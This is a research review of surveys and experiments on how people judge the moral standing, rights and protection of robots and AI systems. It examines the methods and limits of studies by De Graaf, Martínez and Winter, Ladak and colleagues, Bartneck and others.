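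Some participants may have rejected the supposition instead. Someone who thinks machines can't feel pain may give a low score to every question that asks them to imagine one that does. The researchers acknowledge that participants could have interpreted these conditional questions in different ways. Question order may also have affected the answers. It was random, so about half of the participants had already imagined robots with pain, pleasure and feelings when they reached the list of rights.

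### Which beliefs went with support for rights?

The researchers also looked within each group for the beliefs that best predicted support. In the middle group, only expecting robots to have feelings predicted support for sociopolitical rights, and it explained 19 percent of the variation. In the other two groups, expecting robots to be able to think was the strongest predictor. Support for maintenance rights depended more on whether people expected robots to be able to interact with the world, at least in the favourable and middle groups.

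These details probably won't replicate well. The researchers used stepwise regression, in which a program adds or removes predictors according to how well they fit the data, so small changes in a sample can change which ones it selects. In the favourable group, for example, people who found cognition a more convincing reason for rights were slightly less supportive of sociopolitical rights, once the program accounted for their expectations about robots' thinking. It's hard to see why that would be true of people in general.

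*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2021), an earlier analysis of only the 200 American participants, found four groups of respondents instead of three. In the group most favourable to sociopolitical rights, which had just 25 members, expecting robots to have feelings predicted support. In the larger study a year later, expecting robots to think predicted support in the favourable group instead. Both studies divided the rights into almost the same two sets, but the later one isn't an independent replication because those 200 Americans make up nearly half of its sample.

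Only the general link between expecting more of robots and granting them more holds up, and it doesn't show that one causes the other. Believing that robots will feel pain may lead people to want rights for them, but people who already like robots may be more willing both to believe they will feel pain and to give them rights.

The results also complicate Starmans and Friedman's account of ownership, in which autonomy matters but emotional capacity doesn't. Participants who found pain, feelings and conscience convincing as reasons for granting robots rights tended to find independent action convincing too. A survey that asks people to rate both kinds of reason can't separate them nearly as well as the 2016 experiments could.

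The groups differed by age and place, but these differences explain less than they might seem to. People aged 55 and over were more common among the sceptics. This fits the idea that people become less concerned for robots as they age, but it could equally be a difference between generations. Americans were more common in the favourable group and Europeans in the sceptical one. But the Americans answered in April 2020 and the others in May 2021, and the samples also differed in age and education. De Graaf and colleagues sensibly call a cultural explanation premature.

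### Do adults put protection before liberty?

All three groups preferred maintenance rights to sociopolitical rights, by 0.90 points in the favourable group, 1.85 in the middle group and 1.48 among the sceptics. This resembles the children's preference, but only one of the six maintenance rights is clearly a protection from harm. Most of the difference could come from people's willingness to let robots have electricity, which is not a moral concession.

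The AIMS result has a similar weakness. It compares respect with legal rights, which can protect someone from harm as well as give them freedom. In a fair test, researchers would ask the same adults, in the same words, about a harm and a restriction of liberty. For example, they could ask whether it's all right to torment a robot and whether it's all right to make it work against its stated wishes.

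In a 2021 study, Banks asked adults to describe, in their own words, good and bad ways for humans to treat a robot they had watched, under moral headings such as care, fairness and liberty. Participants could readily imagine robots benefiting or suffering at human hands, and their examples ranged from damaging a robot's body to recognizing it as a person. So adults can make sense of the idea of wronging a robot, even without physical harm. But because Banks supplied liberty as a heading, her results can't show how many people would have thought of it unprompted, or whether they would put it before the owner's wishes.

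Adults probably favour protection over liberty, as both surveys suggest. The evidence is much weaker than it is for children, because no published adult figure shows whether the same people object to harm and accept ownership. The AIMS researchers found that 29 percent of the 2024 national sample owned an AI or robotic device, but people can own a robot vacuum cleaner without believing that a sentient robot could be property.

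### The missing question about experiments

There is even less evidence about adults' views on experimentation. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how many adults think it is all right to experiment on a robot or AI system. Nearly all the adolescents in Shen's study allowed the experiment on Momo, but their reasons are unknown, so their answers offer little guidance about adults. Adults might agree, or they might be more protective of a system that can discuss the experiment with them.

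Support for welfare standards wouldn't show whether people object to experiments on sentient AI. Many people accept both experiments on mice and the welfare rules that laboratories follow, so a person could want strict protection for sentient AI and still think that scientists may experiment on it. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI wouldn't show this either, since supporters may have no view on what to do with a sentient system that already exists.

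The question is also harder to ask now than it was in 2015. Developers test AI systems constantly, and most people would see nothing wrong with checking whether a chatbot can do arithmetic. People who told a pollster it was all right to "experiment on AI" might be thinking of ordinary software testing. The pollster would have to specify what the experiment involved, such as deleting a system's memories or putting it in a situation where it appeared distressed.

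A survey comparing these entities would also have to treat consent the same way for each of them, which Shen's question did not do. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's typed "yes" is consent, given that its developer trained it to produce such answers. The survey could ask about the experiment twice, once where the chatbot agrees and once where it objects, and ask both versions about a human and a pet as well. The answers would show whether adults think a machine's refusal counts.

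## Where do adults rank robots among people, animals and other things?

American adults generally rank robots above ordinary objects but below animals, including ants. Even when asked to assume that an AI can feel, they want the law to protect it much less than animals and only about as much as corporations. Participants in one experiment found abusing a robot about as unacceptable as abusing a man, but they were judging the abuse rather than the victim's status.

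### Nine groups and the law

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked US adults how much the law should protect machines that can feel pleasure and pain, and asked the same about eight other groups. They recruited 1,069 people through Prolific and excluded eight who got a simple multiplication wrong, leaving 1,061. Participants rated how much their country's legal system protects each group's welfare and how much it should, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible").

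Participants then said which groups include at least some "persons", and which should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. Lawyers call this right "standing", which is different from moral standing. The percentages in the table count everyone who accepted or leaned towards each idea. The rest include people who answered "it depends" or said they didn't know enough, so not all of them were opposed.

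| Group | Current protection (0–100) | Desired protection (0–100) | Includes some "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Humans of the next 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| Humans in other countries | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
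| Humans of the distant future | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI ranked second to last in desired protection, 23 points below animals and two points above corporations. It ranked last on personhood and lawsuits.

The order of the other groups depends heavily on the question. Corporations are last in desired protection, yet two thirds of participants would let them sue, and more participants thought that corporations include persons than thought that animals do. The environment is second in desired protection, although few people can believe that a river suffers. Participants probably want to protect it largely for the people and animals that depend on it. A high rating in this survey therefore doesn't imply much moral standing.

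Martínez and Winter conclude that people don't regard the capacity for pleasure and pain as enough for legal rights. This conclusion depends on participants having accepted the description of the AI, and some may have rejected it, as in De Graaf and colleagues' survey. The description also didn't specify how much the AI felt, so a participant who imagined an AI with the feelings of a shrimp could reasonably want less protection for it than for a dog.

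Participants wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had. The gap was 26 points, smaller than for six of the eight other groups, including animals (32) and the environment (44). Martínez and Winter write that the difference between desired and current protection was higher for AI than for virtually any other group, but this is true only of the ratios they calculated. The ratio for AI is high partly because its current rating is so low.

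Even that low rating was too high, since legal systems gave AI practically no protection in 2021. People who know little about a subject may avoid the ends of a scale, and some of those who rated the protection they wanted for sentient AI near 50 may simply have been unsure.

Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to consider some of it to be persons. The two groups didn't differ significantly on whether it should be able to sue.

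### Law professors and AI researchers

Law professors were much less willing than the public to call an AI a person. In an earlier survey by Martínez and Tobia of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools, just over 6 percent counted some artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. Martínez and Winter think that lawyers and laypeople probably understand the word "person" differently, because they also answered very differently about other groups. This is plausible, since three quarters of the public said that unions include persons, perhaps because unions have human members. But the public's question specified sentient AI, while the professors' question seems to have been about "artificially intelligent beings" in general, which may account for some of the gap.

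In another earlier survey, of 500 law professors from around the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for letting sentient AI sue. A similar share of the public, 35 percent, thought it should be able to. Martínez and Winter take this as a sign that lay intuitions align well with the law. However, the professors were interpreting existing law while the public was saying what the law should be, so a professor could see a legal basis for such lawsuits and still think them a bad idea. The professors also favoured less protection for sentient AI than for animals or the environment, which is better evidence that they agree with the public.

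The order was similar after ChatGPT appeared. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, also recruited through Prolific, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The questions were about AI with "subjective experience", meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Support for protecting such AI was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Both groups were divided on whether to protect the AI's welfare for its own sake.

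Respondents agreed more than they disagreed that such AI should be respected, protected by the law and cared for like pets. They gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and a set of "computing rights" that included energy and updates. In De Graaf and colleagues' survey, by contrast, energy and updates belonged to the more popular set of rights. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two surveys described the machines and grouped the rights differently.

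Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67 percent, but the median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had such experience was only 5 percent.

### Thirteen characters, two at a time

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) studied beliefs about minds, including those of machines, by asking visitors to a website to compare 13 characters. One was Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. The others included a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee and the respondent.

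In each survey, the respondent compared 13 characters in all 78 possible pairs on a single quality, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. The five-point scale ran from "much more" for one character to "much more" for the other, with "both equally" in the middle. Separate surveys covered 18 mental capacities, and the researchers averaged each character's 12 comparisons to get its score for a capacity. The 2,040 participants completed 2,399 surveys.

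The researchers used factor analysis and found two dimensions, experience (feeling) and agency (planning and acting). Reinecke and colleagues later measured the same two dimensions in their research on Drew. In the earlier study, agency also included morality, thought and the ability to recognise emotions.

Ordinary adults scored highest on both agency and experience, according to Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), while the dead woman had almost none of either. An infant had a lot of experience but little agency, and God had a lot of agency but little experience. The robot was more like God than like the dog. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results, placing the robot's agency between that of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, and its experience at about the same level as the dead woman's. The robot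 ranked above the dog and the frog on agency and below both on experience.

Protection was more closely linked to experience than to agency. In another survey, respondents said which of two characters it would be more painful for them to harm. Across the 13 characters, their answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Answers about which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.22 with experience and 0.82 with agency. People who think a robot can plan but not feel may therefore be ready to blame it and have few qualms about harming it.

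The correlations are imprecise because they are calculated across 13 characters, not 2,040 people. A standard 95 percent interval for the correlation between agency and reluctance to harm runs from about −0.34 to 0.71, so agency could matter quite a lot. The correlations also can't show that individuals who attribute more feeling to a robot are more reluctant to harm it.

The question was also about the respondent's own distress, not about whether the harm was wrong. Gray and colleagues may have influenced the answers by describing the dog as Charlie, "a beloved member of the Graham family", while giving the frog neither a name nor a family. Some of the reluctance to harm the dog could be affection.

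Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that it is premature to conclude that people divide mental life into just two parts. The two-part division counts both hunger and embarrassment as experience, but someone could easily think that a robot gets embarrassed but never hungry.

### Below an ant and a river

Ladak and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with 975 US adults from Prolific. It covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, and each participant rated a random 13 of the 26 after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Participants said how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. The researchers averaged the two answers into a score from 0 to 100 for what they call "moral patiency", which is a reasonable measure of moral standing.

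A rock scored lowest, at 11.7, and an adult human highest, at 95.4. Among the AI systems, the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, at 18.4, which wasn't significantly different from a hard drive's score. Jennie, a lifelike robot puppy, scored highest, at 35.9. Every AI system, including ChatGPT, scored below an ant, a river and a corporation.

Participants thought the river had slightly less capacity for feeling than Jennie, yet they gave it much higher moral standing, presumably because they were thinking of the people and wildlife that a damaged river would harm. Answers about robots might similarly reflect the cost to an owner, although Ladak and colleagues ran an additional analysis and consider this an unlikely explanation for their results.

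Ladak and colleagues review other studies in which robots rank equally low. Pauketat and Anthis found that people place "robots" and "artificial intelligence" further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees and murderers. Rottman and colleagues found that people put an intelligent robot, a supercomputer and a self-driving car at the outer edge of their moral concern.

*MoralityGym* (2026), a set of moral dilemmas for testing AI agents, uses this order in a rule that puts avoiding harm to humans first, animals second and robots last. It justifies the rule with earlier research, not a new survey.

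Any such rank depends on what else is on the list. The same ratings from Ladak and colleagues put Jennie in very different positions:

| Entities compared with Jennie | Jennie's rank |
|---|---|
| Plate, rock, hard drive | 1st of 4 |
| Ant, crab, chicken, cat, chimpanzee | 6th of 6 |
| All 12 entities that aren't AI | 10th of 13 |
| All 25 other entities | 10th of 26 |

Adding the 13 other AI systems moves Jennie into the top half of the list, but every animal still ranks higher. The adolescents in Shen's study also placed a robot above a phone and below a pet when judging whether it was wrong to hit each one. Someone could cite either result as evidence that people see robots as special or as evidence that they see them as unimportant.

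Scores are more informative than ranks because they also show how far apart things are. Jennie's score is 29 percent of the way from the rock's to the adult human's, and the Roomba's is 8 percent. It's unsurprising that sentient AI ranked near the bottom in Martínez and Winter's survey, because the list included no ordinary objects. A phone would almost certainly have ranked lower.

### Kicking a man and kicking a robot

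If people rank robots below ants, they should presumably find kicking a man much worse than kicking a robot. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, tested this with videos by the film company Corridor Digital. The company had filmed men taunting, kicking and eventually shooting an actor, then replaced him with a computer-generated humanoid robot, so the researchers could compare the same abuse with a human and a robot victim.

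In one study, 127 people from Mechanical Turk watched 14 clips of abuse; 59 saw a man being abused and 68 saw a robot. Participants rated the behaviour in each clip on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant "forbidden", 2 "unacceptable", 3 "frowned upon" and 7 "required". The average rating was 2.40 for abusing the man and 2.53 for abusing the robot, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

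The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.4 points, so the ratings might differ, but probably by less than half a point. The researchers excluded 39 people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. With them included, the gap was 0.20 points and closer to significance.

The question was about the behaviour, so the answers don't show that participants gave the robot and the man equal moral standing. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a man who flies into a rage and beats a lifelike robot dog with a baseball bat. Sparrow thinks it is hard not to find this reprehensible, even if the man owns the robot and bought it for this purpose. The robot feels nothing, so the objection may be to the man's character. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, reports that many participants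 who were reluctant to harm an AI said that doing so was "just wrong", reflected bad character or suggested a tendency to harm others. Someone who thinks like this could call abuse of a robot and abuse of a person both unacceptable while believing that only the person was wronged.

The design of the experiment may also have hidden a difference. Each participant rated only one victim, so those who saw the robot could have meant that the behaviour was unacceptable as a way to treat a robot. Most participants would surely have said that kicking the man was worse if the researchers had made them choose, as Gray and colleagues did with their pairs. Those who saw the man also probably realised that nobody had really shot him, which could explain why such violent scenes averaged only between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon".

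An earlier experiment, reported in Bartneck and Hu's *Exploring the abuse of robots*, did find a difference. They adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks, by asking people to shock a robot instead. They concluded that people are less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing other people. It is easy to rate a video as unacceptable, but these participants had an experimenter asking them to continue.

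Bartneck and Keijsers consider the explanation based on character but think it more likely that participants saw the robot as humanlike. They point to two further clips in which the victim fights back. Participants rated fighting back 3.74 when the man did it and 2.99 when the robot did, a significant difference. The researchers argue that if participants had simply disapproved of violence, they should have rated the same acts equally.

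But someone who saw the robot as humanlike would be expected to accept its self-defence as readily as a man's. The result fits at least as well with the view that self-defence is an excuse only for someone who can be hurt, and that a robot can't be. As Bartneck and Keijsers acknowledge, participants may also have found a violent robot frightening, given how many films show robots rising up against people.

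The researchers also suggest that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this to the views of the 15-year-olds who objected to mistreating Robovie but not to owning it, and to common attitudes towards animals. If a dog bites someone, for example, the authorities may have it put down.

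## Which features of a robot or AI system make people more protective?

People are more protective of a robot or AI system if it seems to have emotions, behaves morally or looks human. Researchers have shown this by changing the machine while keeping the question the same. But nearly all their questions are about harming the machine, so the results don't show whether any of these features would make people object to owning it.

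Testing one feature at a time is hard because a robot with a lifelike face usually also talks and shows emotions, whereas a box on wheels may do neither. If participants protect the lifelike robot more, the reason could be its face, its voice or its apparent feelings.

### Choosing between two artificial beings

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used a conjoint experiment to compare 11 features at once. The method is most common in marketing, where a company might show people pairs of imaginary phones, ask which they would buy, and work out from many such choices how much battery life matters compared with price.

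The participants in this experiment were 1,163 US adults from Prolific. Each saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings", which the researchers defined as intelligent entities built by humans, such as robots or computer programs. A table described the two beings side by side, without pictures or names. For each pair, participants chose the being they thought it would be more morally wrong to harm.

Seven of the 11 features came from earlier research, and the researchers added four that people in a pretest had rated as important. Each participant saw seven features, the same ones in every pair, and a computer chose the level of each feature at random. Most levels were "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent". This made humanlike bodies about as common among AIs that expressed a lot of emotion as among AIs that expressed none, so if participants chose the emotional AIs more often, humanlike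 bodies can't be the reason.

Participants had to choose one AI from every pair, so they chose half of the AIs they saw. The published effects imply that they chose about 39 percent of the AIs that expressed no emotions and about 61 percent of those that expressed emotions to a great extent. This difference of 22 percentage points is the average effect across the combinations of other features that participants saw.

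The table gives these effects in percentage points, each with a margin of error of about two points. Each effect is relative to "not at all" unless its row gives a different comparison.

| Feature | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
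| Body (robot-like, then human-like, compared with none) | 6.6 | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence (compared with "somewhat") | – | 8.4 |

Acting on moral judgments and expressing emotions had the largest effects, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Intelligence had the smallest effect, but it may matter more than this suggests, because every AI was at least somewhat intelligent and the comparison was only between "somewhat" and "to a great extent". The same step adds 7.7 points for cooperation and only 4.4 for autonomy.

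The eleventh feature was the AI's purpose. Participants chose AIs made for social companionship more often than subjects of scientific experiments (by 8.2 points), AIs that worked for a business (9.9 points) and AIs made for entertainment (11.5 points). They may have chosen research subjects less often because they thought harming them was more acceptable, given that research is what they are for, or just because they felt more sympathy for companions. The researchers didn't ask whether the experiments were acceptable.

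An example from the article compares two equally autonomous and intelligent beings. One is a robot-like research subject that is highly cooperative but doesn't act on moral judgments. The other is a humanlike companion that is somewhat cooperative and somewhat moral, with a simpler program. The companion gains 11.3 points for moral judgment, 9.3 for its more human body and 8.2 for its purpose as a companion, but loses 7.7 for cooperating less and 5.5 for its simpler program, which leaves it 15.6 points ahead. If the effects add up, a little under two thirds of participants would say that it is more wrong to harm the companion.

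### Good behaviour or signs of a mind?

Four of the five strongest features concern emotions, cooperation and morality, which Ladak, Harris and Anthis group as "prosocial". They suggest that people see AI as a threat and therefore give it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well. They cite two earlier experiments that give this some support. In a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, people hesitated more to switch off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one. In an experiment by Swiderska and Küster, people attributed more capacity for experience to robots with good intentions than to robots with bad or neutral ones.

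But expressing or recognising emotions isn't necessarily prosocial. A robot could express contempt for its owner, and a fraudster can be excellent at recognising emotions. Participants may instead have taken emotions and moral judgment as signs of a mind that someone could hurt. When the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked AIs that seemed more human. That fits this explanation better than the prosocial one, though 20 people are too few to be sure.

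The effect of cooperation is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, because a machine can cooperate without seeming to feel anything. This effect was substantial, but smaller than the effects of moral judgment and expressing emotions. People in the pretest had rated cooperation the most important of 24 features, which suggests that people's stated priorities don't fully predict their choices.

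The researchers expected people to take an AI's attempts to avoid damage as a sign that it could feel pain, but these attempts had only about half as large an effect as expressing emotions. This may be because many machines avoid damage without seeming to feel pain. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, stops at the top of the stairs.

### Having a body and looking human

The conjoint results distinguish the effect of having a body from the effect of looking human. Participants were 6.6 points more likely to choose an AI with a robot-like body than one with no body, and a human-like body added a further 9.3 points. Shen's comparison of a robot and a virtual agent also found that children were more protective of the one with a body. But the robot and the agent had the same cartoonish face, so the study couldn't test the effect of a more human appearance.

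*Robots and AI are not one moral category* (2026) distinguishes moral status, which plausibly depends on whether a system has experiences, from "moral appearance", which depends on the cues people notice. A conscious program without a body would have much the same moral status as a conscious robot, but a robot gives people more cues from which to infer a mind.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis suggest that people may instead prefer human-like bodies simply because they favour whatever looks like one of their own group. They doubt that participants inferred minds from the bodies, since the tables already described other signs of a mind. However, each participant saw only seven features, and about 40 percent of those who read about the AIs' bodies weren't told whether the AIs expressed emotions. These participants could have used the body as a clue to whether the AI had a mind.

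Participants might also have imagined different acts for different AIs, such as kicking a robot but deleting a program. This is less of a worry because, in follow-up interviews, people mostly understood "harm" broadly, as physical or psychological damage, and explained their choices by describing the AIs rather than the acts.

Earlier experiments mostly found that people favour humanlike robots too, but they didn't all measure the same thing. A 2009 study by Riek and colleagues is often cited as evidence that people have more empathy for robots that look more human. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, points out that after each film clip the researchers asked only how sorry participants felt for the protagonist. Participants who scored higher on a general empathy test did not feel sorrier for the robots. Feeling sorry for a character is also different from judging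 that somebody has wronged it.

Robots that don't look human can also win sympathy. In Ladak and colleagues' 2025 ratings of 14 AI systems, a robot puppy had the highest moral standing. Appearance may also matter less to children. In experiments for Sari Nijssen's doctoral thesis, children were more willing to share their stickers with a robot if they thought it behaved like a human, regardless of how it looked, according to IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*. Adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but they distrusted such a robot when their own life needed saving.

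### Robots that make pitiful sounds

Expressed emotion is easier to test than appearance with a real robot, because researchers can change the robot's behaviour without changing its body. In experiments for her doctoral thesis, Marieke Wieringa asked participants to choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. She told Radboud University that most people had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds, according to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*.

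This evidence is valuable because the participants gave something up. But whining is unpleasant to listen to, so some may have chosen the boring task for their own comfort. Testing a robot that made an equally grating noise without sounding sad would help rule this out.

Participants could feel protective of a robot without believing that it was suffering. In Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, Wieringa says people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that simulates distress, and that this can make them slightly more inclined to believe that it is in pain. She warns that companies could make money from this kind of emotional manipulation, for example by charging the owner of a digital pet to stop it from crying.

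Words can have a similar effect to sounds. Harris and Anthis cite a 2008 study by Freier as evidence that people give an artificial entity more moral consideration if it responds verbally to harm, as Robovie did in front of the closet.

### Saving the robot or the humans

Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019), in *Saving the robot or the human?*, used stories that described a robot's inner life, rather than leaving people to judge from its whimpers whether it felt anything. They adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Adult participants had to decide whether to put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people.

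In the first experiment, this individual was a human, a robot that looked human or a robot that was clearly a machine. The researchers also varied the story that introduced it, which was either neutral or gave it human characteristics. *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post that describes both experiments, reports these results:

- Participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, though some refused to sacrifice a robot.
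- They were less willing to sacrifice a robot that looked human than one that looked like a machine.
- They were less willing to sacrifice a robot if the story had given it human characteristics.

Appearance and description each made a difference. In the second experiment, some stories described the robot as having agency and others described it as having feelings. Feelings made people more protective than agency did. Similarly, Gray and colleagues found that people's reluctance to harm a character was much more closely related to its capacity for experience than to its agency. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, which the conjoint researchers cite, describing a robot as able to feel also increased its moral standing, but describing it as able to think did not.

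LMU Munich, the German university where one of the researchers works, publicised the results more dramatically. According to its press release, *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), "many" participants were ready to sacrifice the injured humans once they had learned of the robot's emotional qualities. The release gives no percentage, so "many" could be a small minority. Readers can safely conclude that responses differed between the stories, but they can't tell from this how many people would let humans die for a robot.

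It's also unclear how strange such a choice would be. If a story says a robot has perceptions, pain and emotions, a participant who accepts the story has an ordinary moral reason to hesitate. Participants also learned something about the robot's life, while the injured people were anonymous, and people often care more about individuals they know something about. The neutral stories only partly control for this, because they introduced the robot without making it sympathetic.

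In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, the criminal lawyer Mamak (2021) calls the results alarming, because current law puts human life first and failing to save someone can be a crime. He discusses whether manufacturers should have to mark robots so that people can easily tell them from humans in an emergency. A driver with two seconds to choose whom to hit would have no time to ask which one is the robot. But marking would only help people who might confuse robots with humans, and some participants in Nijssen's experiments hesitated even though they knew which individuals were robots.

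### Do these effects hold for current systems?

Current chatbots have several of the features in the conjoint experiment. They communicate in human language, usually cooperate and are fairly good at recognising emotions in what people write. Yet in Ladak and colleagues' 2025 ratings, ChatGPT had lower moral standing than an ant. The two findings are compatible, because the conjoint experiment only compared AIs with one another. Together they suggest that the features' combined effect is modest, or that people don't give real chatbots credit for them.

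Participants in the 2025 study rated AI systems low on capacity for experience but higher on moral standing. People's concern for these systems therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on believing that they can feel. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* also raises the possibility that people will care about machines they don't think can feel, citing some viewers' distress at videos of people hitting Boston Dynamics robots.

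*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* reports that people are more open to AI sentience when asked about it in the abstract than when they consider a concrete scenario. This is another reason for caution about the earlier experiments. The conjoint experiment was very abstract, so a description such as "expresses emotions to a great extent" might have less effect if participants chatted with the AI first, though it could have more if the AI expressed emotions convincingly.

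*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reviews evidence that people see systems such as ChatGPT as more able to act morally or immorally than to be wronged. Emphasising a system's human-likeness, autonomy, good intentions or capacity for experience increases concern for it, but people still routinely leave AI outside their moral circle. The paper also mentions "clankers", a slur for robots and AI that spread online, presumably among people with plenty of experience of talking machines.

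The newest experiments on robots with bodies use videos of abuse. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 participants physical mistreatment of a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid. Some participants rejected any special protection for robots and thought property law was enough. A related study, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), examined whether a robot that looks almost human gets less protection because people find it creepy. Participants' reasons for objecting varied with the robot's form, and some objected only because the abuser was destroying property.

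Some of the effect of appearance could therefore come from price, since a humanoid robot usually looks more expensive than a robot spider. Price is less likely to have affected the conjoint experiment, which described imaginary beings in writing and gave no prices, though participants may still have assumed that a humanlike body or complex program costs more to replace.

### Harder to harm, but not harder to own

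Participants in the conjoint experiment had to choose which of two AIs it would be more wrong to harm, and couldn't answer that harming both would be fine. If one person rated the wrongness of harming an unemotional AI at 1 out of 100 and an emotional one at 2, and another person rated them at 40 and 90, both would choose the emotional AI every time and their answers would be identical. A large effect therefore shows that a feature often determines which AI people choose, but not that people feel very protective of either one.

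Ladak, Harris and Anthis measured judgments about harm. They acknowledge that moral consideration may have other aspects, including rights, so their results can't simply be extended to those. In their study, having a body made a clear difference to which AI people thought was more wrong to harm. However, they cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people attributed rights to "robots" and "AIs" about equally. The words "robot" and "AI" may not have made people think about bodies, but the contrast suggests that a feature can affect one kind of judgment and not another.

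The features that make people more protective of an AI may not be the ones that make it seem harder to own. In the conjoint experiment, expressing emotions had one of the largest effects and autonomy one of the smallest. In Starmans and Friedman's experiments on ownership, autonomy mattered more than emotions. The studies' methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and an AI that expresses emotions need not have any. Still, neither set of results gives any reason to expect that a robot would seem harder to own because it cries when someone hits it.

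People who want to protect a robot may still accept that someone can own it, as they do with pets. A participant who would save a robot with feelings instead of injured strangers could also think, without contradiction, that the robot should go back to its owner afterwards.

Some researchers ask about more than harm. In one experiment from *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), 519 participants watched a video of what was supposedly a perfectly humanlike robot introducing itself. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would be wrong to harm the robot, let it die, override its will or exploit it for personal gain. The researchers averaged the four ratings into a score for moral concern.

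The four ratings were closely related, with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.89, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.67, so people who objected more to harm also tended to object more to exploitation. But everyone could still have objected much less to exploitation than to harm, and a combined score wouldn't show that difference. Exploitation also differs from ownership, since an employer can exploit workers without owning them.

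A better test would reuse the conjoint method but ask about owning and selling. Researchers could show participants the same pairs of AIs and ask which one it would be more wrong to own or sell, to learn whether autonomy matters more for ownership than emotions do. They could then ask about each AI separately whether owning it would be all right, to learn whether any combination of features leads people to reject ownership altogether.

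## How much do wording and information change the answer?

Support for robot rights ranges from very low to a large majority across surveys, depending on what researchers ask and whom. In their 2021 review, Harris and Anthis list five publications with surveys on whether artificial entities might deserve moral consideration in the future. Agreement with the favourable statements ranged from 9.4 to 70 percent. The surveys differed in wording, nationality and sampling all at once, so Harris and Anthis found it difficult to extract any general trend.

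### The questions behind 9.4 and 70 percent

The lowest figure comes from a 2008 survey of 500 people in Japan. According to the summaries that Sentience Institute published with the review, 9.4 percent agreed that robots should in future have rights similar to those of fetuses, or of coma patients without consciousness or awareness. The comparison is odd because someone who thinks fetuses have no rights could agree with the statement without wanting to give robots any. Someone who wants to protect robots from cruelty might still find it tasteless to compare them with coma patients.

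The same survey included a gentler statement, that people would come to treat robots with affection or consideration, as they do mountains and rivers, although robots have no life. 21.4 percent agreed, more than twice the share that agreed with the statement about rights. The ratio was similar in a 2010 survey of 431 people, where 13.5 percent agreed with the statement about rights and 29.6 percent with the gentler one. Nationality and sampling can't explain the gap, since the same people judged both statements. But the gap reflects more than wording, because affection is a much smaller thing to grant than rights.

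Chinese respondents to the same questions seemed more supportive than Thai or Japanese ones. Nakada (2012), in *Robots and Privacy in Japanese, Thai and Chinese Cultures*, argues that understanding such attitudes requires considering people's broader ideas of a good and virtuous life. If so, the same question may mean slightly different things in the three countries.

The 70 percent comes from a 2005 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. That share of respondents supported human rights for robots that "think and feel like human beings" and pose no threat to people. This wording removes two obvious reasons for refusing them rights, that they feel nothing and that they might be dangerous.

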